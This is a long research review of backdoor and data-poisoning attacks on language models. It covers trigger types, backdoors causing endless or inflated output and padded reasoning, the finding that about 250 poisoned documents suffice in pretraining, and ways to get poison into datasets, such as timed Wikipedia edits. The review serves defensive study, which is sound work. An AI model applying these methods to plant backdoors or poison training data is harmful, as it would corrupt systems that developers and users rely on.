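The answer in every poisoned example was either the trigger phrase or a single random token, depending on the version of the attack. When the researchers inserted the phrase into the test inputs, scores fell by an average of 39.3 points for models trained to repeat the phrase and 20.0 points for models trained to output a random token. An unpoisoned model also lost about 8 points, partly because the phrase replaced names that the reference answers still contained. The poison itself therefore accounts for roughly 31 points of the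 first drop and 12 of the second. Without the phrase, the poisoned models scored 47.4, slightly higher than an unpoisoned model's 46.2.

The decoding method may explain why random outputs did less damage. A model cannot predict a random token, so it learns to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after the trigger it gives 10% to the first token of the correct answer and divides the other 90% among tens of thousands of tokens. Greedy decoding, which Wan and colleagues used, would still choose the correct token, while random sampling would usually choose a wrong one. Greedy decoding may therefore hide a backdoor for random text, though Wan and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

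The very short answers described earlier came from the models trained to repeat the phrase. One possible explanation is that the poisoned answers shared both their wording and their brevity, and the brevity carried over more easily to new tasks. The models produced a different kind of degenerate text from the kind in their training data, so a defender cannot assume that a model's output after a trigger will resemble the poisoned samples.

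The variety of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of samples per task. With 756 poisoned samples concentrated in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than in the unpoisoned model. When the same number was spread over 18 tasks, scores fell by 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run. With 36 tasks, scores fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points in every run. Using only five samples per task lowered scores by an average of 38.8 points, almost as much as using more. These results fit the earlier argument about clean examples, since a model that sees the trigger in only two tasks can learn a rule that applies only to those tasks.

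Larger models were somewhat more resistant. Scores fell by 36.9 points for the model with 770 million parameters and by 25.0 for the one with 11 billion. But in the same paper, larger models were generally easier to poison with an attack that made them judge texts about James Bond as positive. Resistance to one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

The positive-sentiment attack also showed that a model can be slow to learn the trigger. After two passes over the training data, the model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 21% of negative texts that contained the phrase. After ten passes it misjudged 93%, although its accuracy on ordinary validation data rose by only 4.5%. In the completion experiments, GPT-2 was trained on each poisoned sample 20 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn the trigger.

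### What has changed since these experiments

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and their exact thresholds are a poor guide to current models. GPT-2 and T5-small were already small and old when Jiang and colleagues poisoned them, and even the largest model in Wan's study belongs to an earlier generation.

The number of poisoned samples may matter more than the poisoning rate. Jiang and colleagues varied the percentage of poisoned data while keeping each dataset the same size, so they could not tell which of the two mattered. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites later evidence from Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough across model sizes in pretraining, with a similar pattern in fine-tuning. If the number is what matters, "5% of 9,321 samples" is better read as about 470 samples, and an attacker would not need a hundred times as many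 to poison a dataset a hundred times larger.

The earlier figures are more dated than the mechanism. Training still reinforces any conditional rule that improves prediction, and more recent experiments have extended such rules to conditions other than words.

### Triggers that are not fixed words

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes triggers made of particular tokens from semantic triggers, which depend on the input's meaning. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work with less conventional triggers, including short strings spread over a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model. Other researchers have used writing style, input length and the model's own words as triggers.

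For a style trigger, Wei and colleagues had a language model rewrite inputs in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or a legal text without changing their meaning. No single word reveals the trigger, but the training signal is weaker. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B added the attacker's sentence in 11% of tests with a Shakespearean trigger and 2% with a legal one. They attribute these low rates to the length of the normal answer, which dominates the loss when the planted sentence is short. Completion samples in the GPT-2 experiments may have had the same problem.

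Giving the planted sentence extra weight in the loss raised the Shakespearean result by 83 points. This weighting requires control over the training run, which a data contributor does not have. The figures for ordinary fine-tuning therefore better indicate what poisoned data alone can achieve, and they varied greatly between models.

Input length is a more unusual trigger because it leaves the wording of the text completely normal. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when an input reached a certain number of tokens. About 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of 91% in a classification test. To find out what the model was detecting, they altered only the position numbers in short inputs, which the model uses to work out how far apart the tokens are. Tripling the distances activated the backdoor every time, while shifting all the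 positions by the same amount had no effect.

In the length experiments, clean examples that contradicted the trigger could weaken the backdoor. When the trigger was one exact length, the success rate fell from 97% with 20 clean samples of that length to 78% with 100. A trigger that covered all lengths above a threshold was more robust and still worked in 95% of tests. Inputs slightly shorter or longer than the exact length also sometimes activated the backdoor, so a tester could find a length trigger without hitting the exact number by trying inputs of many lengths.

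In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a word that the model itself wrote earlier in the conversation, in response to a harmless question that tends to elicit it. Once the word had appeared, four open models complied with harmful requests in 84% to 100% of tests. But they produced the word in only 22% to 65% of attempts, so the full attack succeeded less often than that.

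None of these three attacks was designed to produce degenerate text. Wei and colleagues made models output a fixed sentence or a wrong label. Wen and colleagues made them give wrong labels, disclose hidden instructions and make unauthorised tool calls. The attack triggered by the model's own words switched off refusals. The fixed sentence is the closest to the medical passage, but it accompanies an otherwise normal answer. A style or a length could presumably trigger gibberish or a loop too, since the training objective is the same, but the success rates for the original targets may not carry over. The model-written trigger would be especially relevant to text completion, because the model continually reads its own output and could activate the backdoor partway through a passage.

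## How can a trigger make a model repeat itself or never stop?

A backdoor can lengthen a model's output by making the end-of-text token unlikely after the trigger. Gao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. Their poisoned models often kept generating for thousands of tokens. Some later attacks also lengthen the output, but the text mostly stays coherent and ends on its own.

### Stopping as a probability

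Suppose that a model gives the end-of-text token the same probability q at every step. Its outputs then have an average length of 1/q tokens, and the share that goes on for at least n tokens is about (1 − q)ⁿ. Ordinary answers in the 2024 experiments averaged roughly 130 tokens, which implies a q of about 0.8%. At that rate, practically no output would reach the experimenters' limit of 16,384 tokens. For half of the outputs to reach it, q has to satisfy

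(1 − q)^16,384 = 0.5

which gives about 0.004%. The probability of stopping has to fall to less than a hundredth of its normal value.

In practice, q is negligible in the middle of a sentence and rises steeply once an answer seems complete. If a model can stop only at the end of a sentence and every sentence has 20 tokens, it passes about 819 possible stopping points before the limit. Half of its outputs will reach the limit if the chance of stopping at each point is about 0.08%. A backdoor therefore has to lower q mainly at the points where an answer could end.

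*PD³F* (2025), a paper on defending models against inputs that cause endless output, tracked the score of the end-of-text token in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during three such attacks. The score stayed low until the output reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. These attacks used hostile inputs rather than poisoned training data, but a backdoor that prevents stopping also has to keep this score low.

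### Asking for repetition

Gao and colleagues first tested whether users could get endless text from unpoisoned models just by asking for it. They wrote 125 requests for things like repeating a word or counting up to 16,000, and gave them to seven models. Each model's responses averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. GPT-4 answered requests for repetition in 10 to 12 tokens on average, so it presumably refused. GPT-3.5 counted until it reached its limit of 4,096 tokens, a reasonable response to being asked to count into the thousands.

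They suspected that models rarely write answers longer than those in their fine-tuning data. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine normal samples and one that repeated a phrase. Making the repetitive sample longer lengthened the model's answers to repetition requests but not its answers to other kinds of request.

When the repetitive sample filled the 16,384-token limit, the average output on 100 repetition requests rose from 489 tokens for GPT-4o and 584 for GPT-4o mini to 16,384 for both, so every output reached the limit. Answers to ordinary questions kept their usual length and quality. The attack cost less than a dollar through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

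The user had to ask for repetition, so the trigger was not hidden. The main test also asked for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions. If each repetition takes about a token, a model that followed the request correctly would have written almost as much as the poisoned one, or more. The better evidence of damage is that the poisoned models kept generating text up to the limit whatever number the user gave.

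The backdoor's effect depended on the kind of text in the poisoned sample. With one counting sample, GPT-4o mini always reached the limit on the exact request from its training data, but sometimes fell short when the number changed. The other three kinds of sample fell short of it even on their own training requests, with average outputs of 396 tokens for extending a string by a fixed rule, 1,433 for a long article and 157 for source code. With three or five poisoned samples out of ten, string extension also reached the limit, but articles and code still did not.

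### A hidden trigger in four open models

In a second set of experiments, the attacker controls the model's training and releases the finished model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the Alpaca instruction dataset with 1% of the samples poisoned. They then added the trigger, a short phrase that mentions the year 2025, to ordinary questions, which no longer had to ask for a long answer.

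The experiments compared three types of attack. In the simplest, the poisoned samples had normal answers without the end-of-text token. In another, the answers were short patterns, also without that token. The most aggressive kept the normal answers, left out the token and added a penalty to the training loss for any probability the model assigned to stopping. The table gives the average number of tokens after the trigger on one of the two sets of test questions.

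| Model | No poisoning | End token left out | Repetition | Fixed rule | Counting | Stopping penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 4,533 | 3,913 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 3,024 | 4,383 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 5,080 | 5,172 | 15,566 |
| Mistral, 7B | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 8,500 | 9,247 | 16,384 |

Leaving out the end-of-text token affected Mistral but made practically no difference to the three Llama models at the lower poisoning rate. At a 5% rate, it also affected the smaller Llama 2, whose outputs averaged 2,122 tokens. Omission alone is therefore a weak attack but not harmless, and a developer whose data processing accidentally drops the token from some samples could see a similar effect.

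The patterned answers worked at much lower poisoning rates. At 0.1%, or about 52 samples if the researchers used the whole Alpaca dataset, Llama 2 still averaged 3,887 tokens with repetition and 3,645 with the fixed rule, but only 539 with counting. Moving the trigger to the start of the question or replacing it with a meaningless string made little difference at the 1% rate.

The most direct evidence that the attack depends on the end-of-text token comes from varying the penalty on stopping. When the penalty was a thousandth of its usual strength, Llama 2 averaged 130 tokens after the trigger, about the same as an unpoisoned model. When it was a hundredth, the average was 13,580. However, only an attacker who controls the training run can add such a penalty, so these figures are weak evidence about the danger from someone who only contributes data.

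The averages of around 4,500 tokens may partly reflect the length of the texts the models were trained on. Meta trained Llama 2 on texts of up to 4,096 tokens and Llama 3 on texts of up to 8,192, and with the repetition pattern each model's average output was slightly longer than its training maximum. Perhaps the pattern broke down soon after the text exceeded the length the model could handle. Training length cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the other two patterns ended much earlier in Llama 3.

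Without the trigger, the poisoned models seemed normal. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated their answers within 0.2 points of those from models with clean fine-tuning, and their average length changed by fewer than 40 tokens. If one ordinary answer in a hundred had run to the limit, the average would have risen by about 160 tokens, so accidental activation must have been rare. A higher poisoning rate made the attack easier to notice. With the penalty and 10% poisoning, Llama 2's ordinary answers grew to 392 tokens, about three times their usual length.

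### Why regular patterns keep going

Leaving the end-of-text token out of a training sample does not teach the model to avoid writing it. If the sample ends after the last word of a normal answer, it gives no training signal about what comes next. The model still learns from the clean samples to stop when an answer is complete, and the answer after the trigger looks complete.

A pattern has no natural last item, so a model trained on one learns to continue it far past the point where the training sample ended. In a sample that repeats one word, every position looks much like the final one, and at every position except the last the model learns that another copy comes next. Counting works the same way, although the model has to work out each new number. An article is different because its closing sentence is unlike its opening, so learning to continue after the opening does not teach the model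 to continue after the close.

This would explain why the patterned samples could be so short. The attack reached nearly its full strength when repetitive answers were longer than 5 tokens and answers with the other patterns were longer than 20. The length of the training answers therefore does not generally limit the length of the output, although the GPT-4o experiment might suggest that it does. A filter that searches training data only for unusually long answers would miss these samples.

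Once the pattern has started, the self-reinforcement effect described earlier makes each further copy more probable, which leaves less probability for stopping. Gao and colleagues mostly sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes stopping even less likely because it roughly squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. If the next item in a pattern has a probability of 99.35% and the end-of-text token has the remaining 0.65%, the chance of stopping falls to about 0.004%, the value needed for half of the outputs to reach the limit. The backdoor therefore does not have to suppress the end-of-text token nearly as far as the first calculation implied.

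### Is the long output repetitive?

The poisoned GPT-4o models repeated the requested word. For the hidden trigger, Gao and colleagues measured only the length of the output, which does not show how repetitive it was. Models trained on patterns presumably continued those patterns. The output of models trained with the penalty on stopping is harder to judge because their training answers were normal. After answering the question, such a model has to write another 16,000 tokens, which could be a loop, new questions and answers, or text that drifts from one subject to the next. *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) calls the output of the 2024 attack "meaningless", but average lengths cannot confirm this.

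A loop is the most likely outcome, because unpoisoned models readily fall into one. But a study can measure loops directly, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*. They used hostile images and prompts, without poisoning, to make several models that accept images repeat themselves, and reported the share of outputs that looped separately from output length. Under one attack, one model looped in every test and averaged 1,834 tokens, while another looped in only 32% of tests but still averaged 1,395 tokens.

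In the same study, a fixed length limit shortened the output without stopping the repetition. It cut one model's average from 4,096 tokens to 62, which saved computing time, but all of the model's outputs still contained loops and the user got no better answer.

### Agents that get stuck

Gao and colleagues also poisoned agents, which are models that act through other software. After the trigger, a coding agent wrote a program that never ends, and an agent that operates a computer issued a command to wait about 28 hours. A shopping agent chose a product whose purchase button did not work. The attacker would have to place that product on the site beforehand.

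With 1% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked in every test of the coding agents, and their success on ordinary programming problems changed by less than one percentage point. With 0.1% poisoned, it worked in 23% of tests on one set of problems and 98% on another. For the computer and shopping agents, 20% of the data was poisoned, and they performed the planted action in 90% to 100% of tests. With 5% poisoned, the larger model still performed it in 80% of computer tasks and 75% of shopping tasks.

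These results show that a trigger can stop an agent from finishing its task, but most of them do not involve degenerate text. The endless program is only a few words long and the waiting command is even shorter, so a test for repeated phrases or long output would not detect either one. An ordinary time limit on programs and commands would unblock the agent, though the task would still fail. The shopping agent is closer to a repetition loop, since it is supposed to keep trying to buy the product. But the success rate measures whether an agent took the planted action, not how many times it tried again.

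Agents can also get stuck without poisoned training. In *LoopTrap* (2026), an attacker inserts instructions into an agent's working context, which makes the agent treat its task as still incomplete.

### Longer answers that still end

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of excessive output. In "overthinking", the text remains relevant to the task and the model can still stop normally. In "unbounded drift", the model strays from the task, loses the ability to stop, or both. The 2024 attack on open models causes unbounded drift, while several later backdoors cause overthinking.

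The clearest example is from October 2026. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, trained models to summarize lawsuits and news articles either tersely or at length. In 2% of the requests for a terse summary, they added a trigger and supplied the long summary as the answer. The attacker's aim is to raise the user's bill, since a model's output can cost five times as much per token as its input. The researchers, who also built a detector for such backdoors, measured the attack by the inflation rate:

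inflation rate = 100% × (average tokens with the trigger) / (average tokens for a plain terse request)

A rate of 100% means the trigger has no effect. Across four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, the rate was 618% to 727% for the lawsuits and 164% to 229% for the news articles. The same trigger changed the length of clean models' summaries by less than 7%. Most of the difference between the two datasets comes from the training examples, where the long summaries had about five times as many tokens as the short ones for the lawsuits and about three times as many for the news articles.

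The trigger made summaries longer without filling them with nonsense. A separate language model rated the factual consistency of the smallest model's triggered lawsuit summaries at 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.34 for its long summaries written at the user's request. It rated triggered summaries at least as relevant and consistent as terse ones for every model and dataset. Li and colleagues capped the output at 512 tokens for lawsuits and 256 for news, so they could not have observed an endless answer. But the triggered lawsuit summaries matched the long reference texts about as well as the requested long summaries did, which they would not have done if many had ended in loops.

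Unlike in the 2024 attack, each poisoned sample here has a proper ending, so the model learns to stop later, after a longer but complete answer. The user pays for perhaps 200 tokens instead of 30, but the text is not degenerate.

A user could easily set off one version of this backdoor by accident, just by asking for a short summary. The clean training samples used the word "Tersely" to request brevity, and the poisoned samples used "Briefly". The poisoned models also wrote long summaries in response to several other words for "briefly". Clean models did this too, probably because they had seen only "Tersely" in fine-tuning, but to a much lesser extent.

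### Longer reasoning

An attacker could also add text to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because users often pay for this reasoning but rarely read it. Reasoning can become very long even without an attack. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that on hard problems, Nemotron-4B either finished within 2,000 tokens, with 88% of its answers correct, or wrote 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% correct.

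In July 2025 Yi and colleagues planted a backdoor whose strength can be adjusted by repeating the trigger word. Each copy of the word prompts the model to add another redundant step to its reasoning. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 200 poisoned and 100 clean samples. With one or two copies of the trigger, the reasoning was 2.2 to 5.8 times as long as that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Models trained on samples with up to three copies wrote even more when given four. Telling the model to be concise did not prevent the effect.

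The added steps begin with phrases such as "Let's double-check" and then verify the result or try another method. The content is repetitive because the model has already solved the problem, but the text does not loop word for word. In one example about a jigsaw puzzle, the reasoning grew from 117 tokens to 289 with one copy of the trigger and 368 with two, and the answer stayed correct. The researchers did not measure repetition across all outputs.

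The triggered models were less accurate than cleanly fine-tuned ones in only three of 30 comparisons, by at most three percentage points, and were often much more accurate. These gains are probably less impressive than they look. After clean fine-tuning on short solutions, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved only 28% to 38% of the competition problems in MATH-500, which is low for a reasoning model, and used fewer than 300 tokens per problem. Fine-tuning may have cut its reasoning too short, and the extra checks may have restored some of it.

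In November 2025, *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stronger attack. Its poisoned samples had a long passage of fluent but empty deliberation before the real reasoning, and its trigger was an oddly worded request to re-examine one's reasoning. Compared with a clean model without the trigger, the attack made the reasoning 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K, which has easier problems. Because the trigger is a request for more care, it might also lengthen a clean model's reasoning, but hardly thirtyfold.

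For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained one model on samples that repeated the correct reasoning several times.

| Repetitions in the training samples | Increase on MATH-500 | Increase on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 times | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 8.4 times |
| 9 | 37 times | 141 times |
| 12 | 46 times | 204 times |

Nine copies with a few linking phrases should make the reasoning about nine or ten times as long, so the jump in length between six and nine repetitions is too large for the model to have merely copied its training samples. The model probably learned to keep repeating but not when to stop, much as GPT-4o did not follow the number of repetitions in a request. If so, a small change in the training data turned a backdoor meant to produce longer reasoning into one that produces loops.

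The repetitive version was also easier to detect. A classifier that used features such as vocabulary and sentence length distinguished its reasoning from normal reasoning with 89% accuracy, compared with 67% for the fluent version. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The two results match eight and six correct answers out of nine, so the test may have included very few texts.

*BadThink* describes the final answers as mostly unaffected, but this holds only for the larger models. On GSM8K, the reported change in accuracy after the trigger reached −82% for the smallest model and −86% for one with 7 billion parameters. These negative values are far more plausibly losses, as in the paper's discussion, than improvements, as its formula implies. For the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the change was at most 8% in either direction in the main tests.

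Each test used only 15 problems, and Liu and colleagues removed outliers and "degenerate traces" before calculating their results. Removing these makes sense for a study of fluent overthinking, but the results therefore don't show how often the trigger made a model produce degenerate text.

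## How many poisoned documents make a model answer a trigger with gibberish?

Souly and colleagues found in October 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few for any of them. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the training set, which contradicted the usual assumption that an attacker has to control a certain percentage of the data.

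### The main experiment

The researchers pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes, with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and twice as many tokens, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained a model with each of three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

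Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. One reason for choosing gibberish was that it shows up directly in a base model. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests does not show up there, because a base model continues harmful text even without the trigger and only learns to refuse in post-training.

In the test, the models continued 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger appended. By the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, above the threshold of 50.

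The strength of the effect varied across models. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the smallest model ended with a rise in perplexity of about 240, while the three larger ones ended between roughly 400 and 520. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460. Dilution cannot explain the smallest model's weaker result, because it had the least clean text to dilute the poison. It may have learned less from each document.

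The timing is better evidence for a fixed number than the final scores are. With 500 poisoned documents in the training data, gibberish started to appear after 20% to 25% of training, when a model had seen 100 to 125 of them. With 250, the three larger models needed 45% to 60% of training, or about 110 to 150 poisoned documents, and the smallest needed about 75%, or nearly 190. After the same number of poisoned documents, a model trained with 250 had read twice as much clean text as one trained with 500, but this made little difference. The minimum is probably between 100 and 250, and the researchers tested no number in between.

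### Why a fixed number changes the threat

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, their share of the training data was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

This model's training data contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens. The table compares the four model sizes. Its last column shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need if success required them to make up the same share of the training data as in the smallest model.

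| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Earlier research on pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. Enlarging a dataset would give some protection if the attacker had to poison a fixed share of it, but it gives none if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents. A larger dataset also draws on more websites, each of which is another possible place to plant poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow.

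Anthropic takes a less alarming view in its summary of the same study. It argues that attackers have been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any particular text into a developer's dataset, rather than by the number of documents needed. Both points can be true, because a lower number helps only an attacker who can already get text into the dataset.

The finding also comes from a limited range of experiments, which stopped at 260 billion tokens and 40 tokens per parameter. Many current models exceed both by a wide margin. Developers have trained some models on more than 10 trillion tokens, of which 250 such documents would make up about 0.000004%.

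### Why does clean text not dilute the poison?

Larger models generally learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they read, as Souly and colleagues mention. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model with 600 million parameters started to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on half the normal amount of data, the normal amount or double.

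A simpler reason may be that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to overwrite what the model has learned about it. Rare strings make good triggers in fine-tuning for the same reason. The model could still forget the association by accident as its weights change, but forgetting must have been slow in these runs, because the effects of documents a billion tokens apart added up.

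Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from many stages of training, to test whether the result held for another behaviour. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, and little on their share of the data.

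They also started from checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. A batch is the group of samples a model processes before each update of its weights. Four batches of only poisoned samples planted the backdoor in all three cases, so training on four times as much clean text beforehand did not make the model harder to poison.

The language backdoor was hard to notice. On eight standard tests, a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model. Strings similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor at first, but rarely did so after more training on clean data. Testers could therefore be less likely to find a backdoor by accident if it was planted early in training.

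### Documents, tokens or training steps?

In the Pythia experiments, the model needed more poisoned samples when they made up a larger part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. With 1,024 samples in a batch, 1,024 poisoned samples are spread over ten updates if they make up a tenth of each batch, but only two if they make up half.

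The hypothesis is plausible, but the number of updates can't be the only factor either. Four updates were enough when every sample in the batch was poisoned, while the gibberish backdoor took more than 100 documents, most of which probably arrived in separate batches. The amount of poison in each update presumably matters too, although the two experiments also differed in the model and the planted behaviour.

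The main experiment cannot show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, training updates or tokens. In a long training run, 250 randomly scattered documents nearly always end up in different batches, so they also amount to about 250 updates and about 420,000 tokens. The researchers did not vary document length independently of the number of documents. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could simply make the page bigger. That would help if the number of tokens matters, but perhaps much less if the number of updates does.

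### What the fine-tuning experiments add

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger and refuse them otherwise. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. For β poisoned samples among n in total, they fitted the formula

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

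According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit similar data about as well. These fits are also rough. The formula for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 to 37 samples for a success rate of 80%, but the language-switching experiments needed between 50 and 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since changing one constant from 0.9 to 0.94 would raise the estimate to between 54 and 63.

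The design of the Llama experiments made it more likely that a fixed number of poisoned samples would suffice, whatever the size of the dataset. For every poisoned sample, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only the number of harmless samples varied independently. The results show that adding unrelated data does not weaken the backdoor, but they provide little evidence about data that contradicts it. The experiments with length triggers showed that clean samples that contradict the trigger can weaken a backdoor. The web contains such samples for a common phrase but not for a meaningless string, so a backdoor triggered by a common phrase might well need more poisoned samples in a larger dataset.

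The required number also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate, but the lowest learning rate required 90. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes with dataset size when the settings stay the same.

The order of the training samples also mattered. Twenty poisoned samples were enough to plant the Llama backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning, but about 100 were needed at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that training on harmless samples first makes the poison harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation.

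Other work supports the finding that model size matters little in fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues taught their length trigger to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and both small and large models learned it.

### Tests from 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the gibberish experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. In the closest later work on pretraining, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. A test prompt counted as a success if the agent did so in at least one of 32 attempts.

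With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and a certain kind of file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. This fits the idea that larger models learn more from the same poisoned data. It does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed as the amount of training text grows, because all three models read the same amount.

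Small numbers of poisoned documents had much less effect than in the gibberish experiment. With a rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model ran the program on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that made every model in the 2025 study write gibberish. The comparison favours gibberish, because Hu and colleagues tested their models after post-training and Souly and colleagues tested theirs before it. Even so, 250 documents may not be enough for every behaviour an attacker might want. How the documents are written can matter as much as how many there are. At the same poisoning rate, two kinds of document gave success rates of 92.7% and 3.2%.

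Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) give some indirect support for a fixed amount of poison, rather than a fixed share of the training data, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They poisoned models with claims that one company is better than a rival, without using a trigger, and measured how much more often the models preferred that company. With the share of poison fixed at 0.001%, the increase was 3.0 percentage points for a model with 65 million parameters and 11.2 for one with 1.3 billion. The larger model had trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore 20 times as much poison.

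Their results also allow a comparison they did not make, between models that saw similar amounts of poison but at shares of the training data that differ by a factor of ten. The token counts are calculated from their ratio of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model and share | Shift | Larger model and share | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 points | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 points |
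| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 points | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 points |

Three of the four pairs agree to within two points, but the other fits poorly. The last two pairs are weaker evidence because the shift levels off near 20 points whatever the dose. Overall, the amount of poison predicts the effect better than its share of the training data does, although the larger models may also have learned more from each token.

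General damage to a model seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poisoning worsens a model's predictions of clean text. For a poisoned share ε, they found approximately

(perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. The exponent a was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective depended smoothly on ε around a well-defined optimum, the damage would normally grow with the square of the share, so something less regular must be going on. They propose that rare examples in the data are responsible.

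The damage shrinks as the poisoned share of the dataset shrinks, whatever the exponent a. If a were 1, halving the share would halve the damage. A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so the harm to ordinary text should fade as the dataset grows, while the backdoor keeps working. This is an extrapolation, because Halder and colleagues used larger shares than a typical backdoor attack does, but it is consistent with the 2025 models, which produced normal output when the trigger was absent.

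### How could an outsider get text into a training set?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference on this question, uses Wikipedia as one of its examples. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia instead of the live site. A malicious edit that is present when an article is copied stays in the snapshot, even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that an attacker with good timing could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

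These figures are estimates of what an attacker could do, since the researchers made no edits. They made cautious assumptions about timing but ignored limits on how fast people can edit and bans on abusive accounts, and they concede that such obstacles would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. If each edit had a 6.5% chance of lasting into the snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits for 250 to last. Random characters appearing in thousands of articles would be hard to miss.

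Wikipedia's share of training data is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues convert the 6.5% of Wikipedia into about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset, which implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of Dolma. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3 and criticise earlier work for concentrating on such a small source. However, if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset, a small source is enough.

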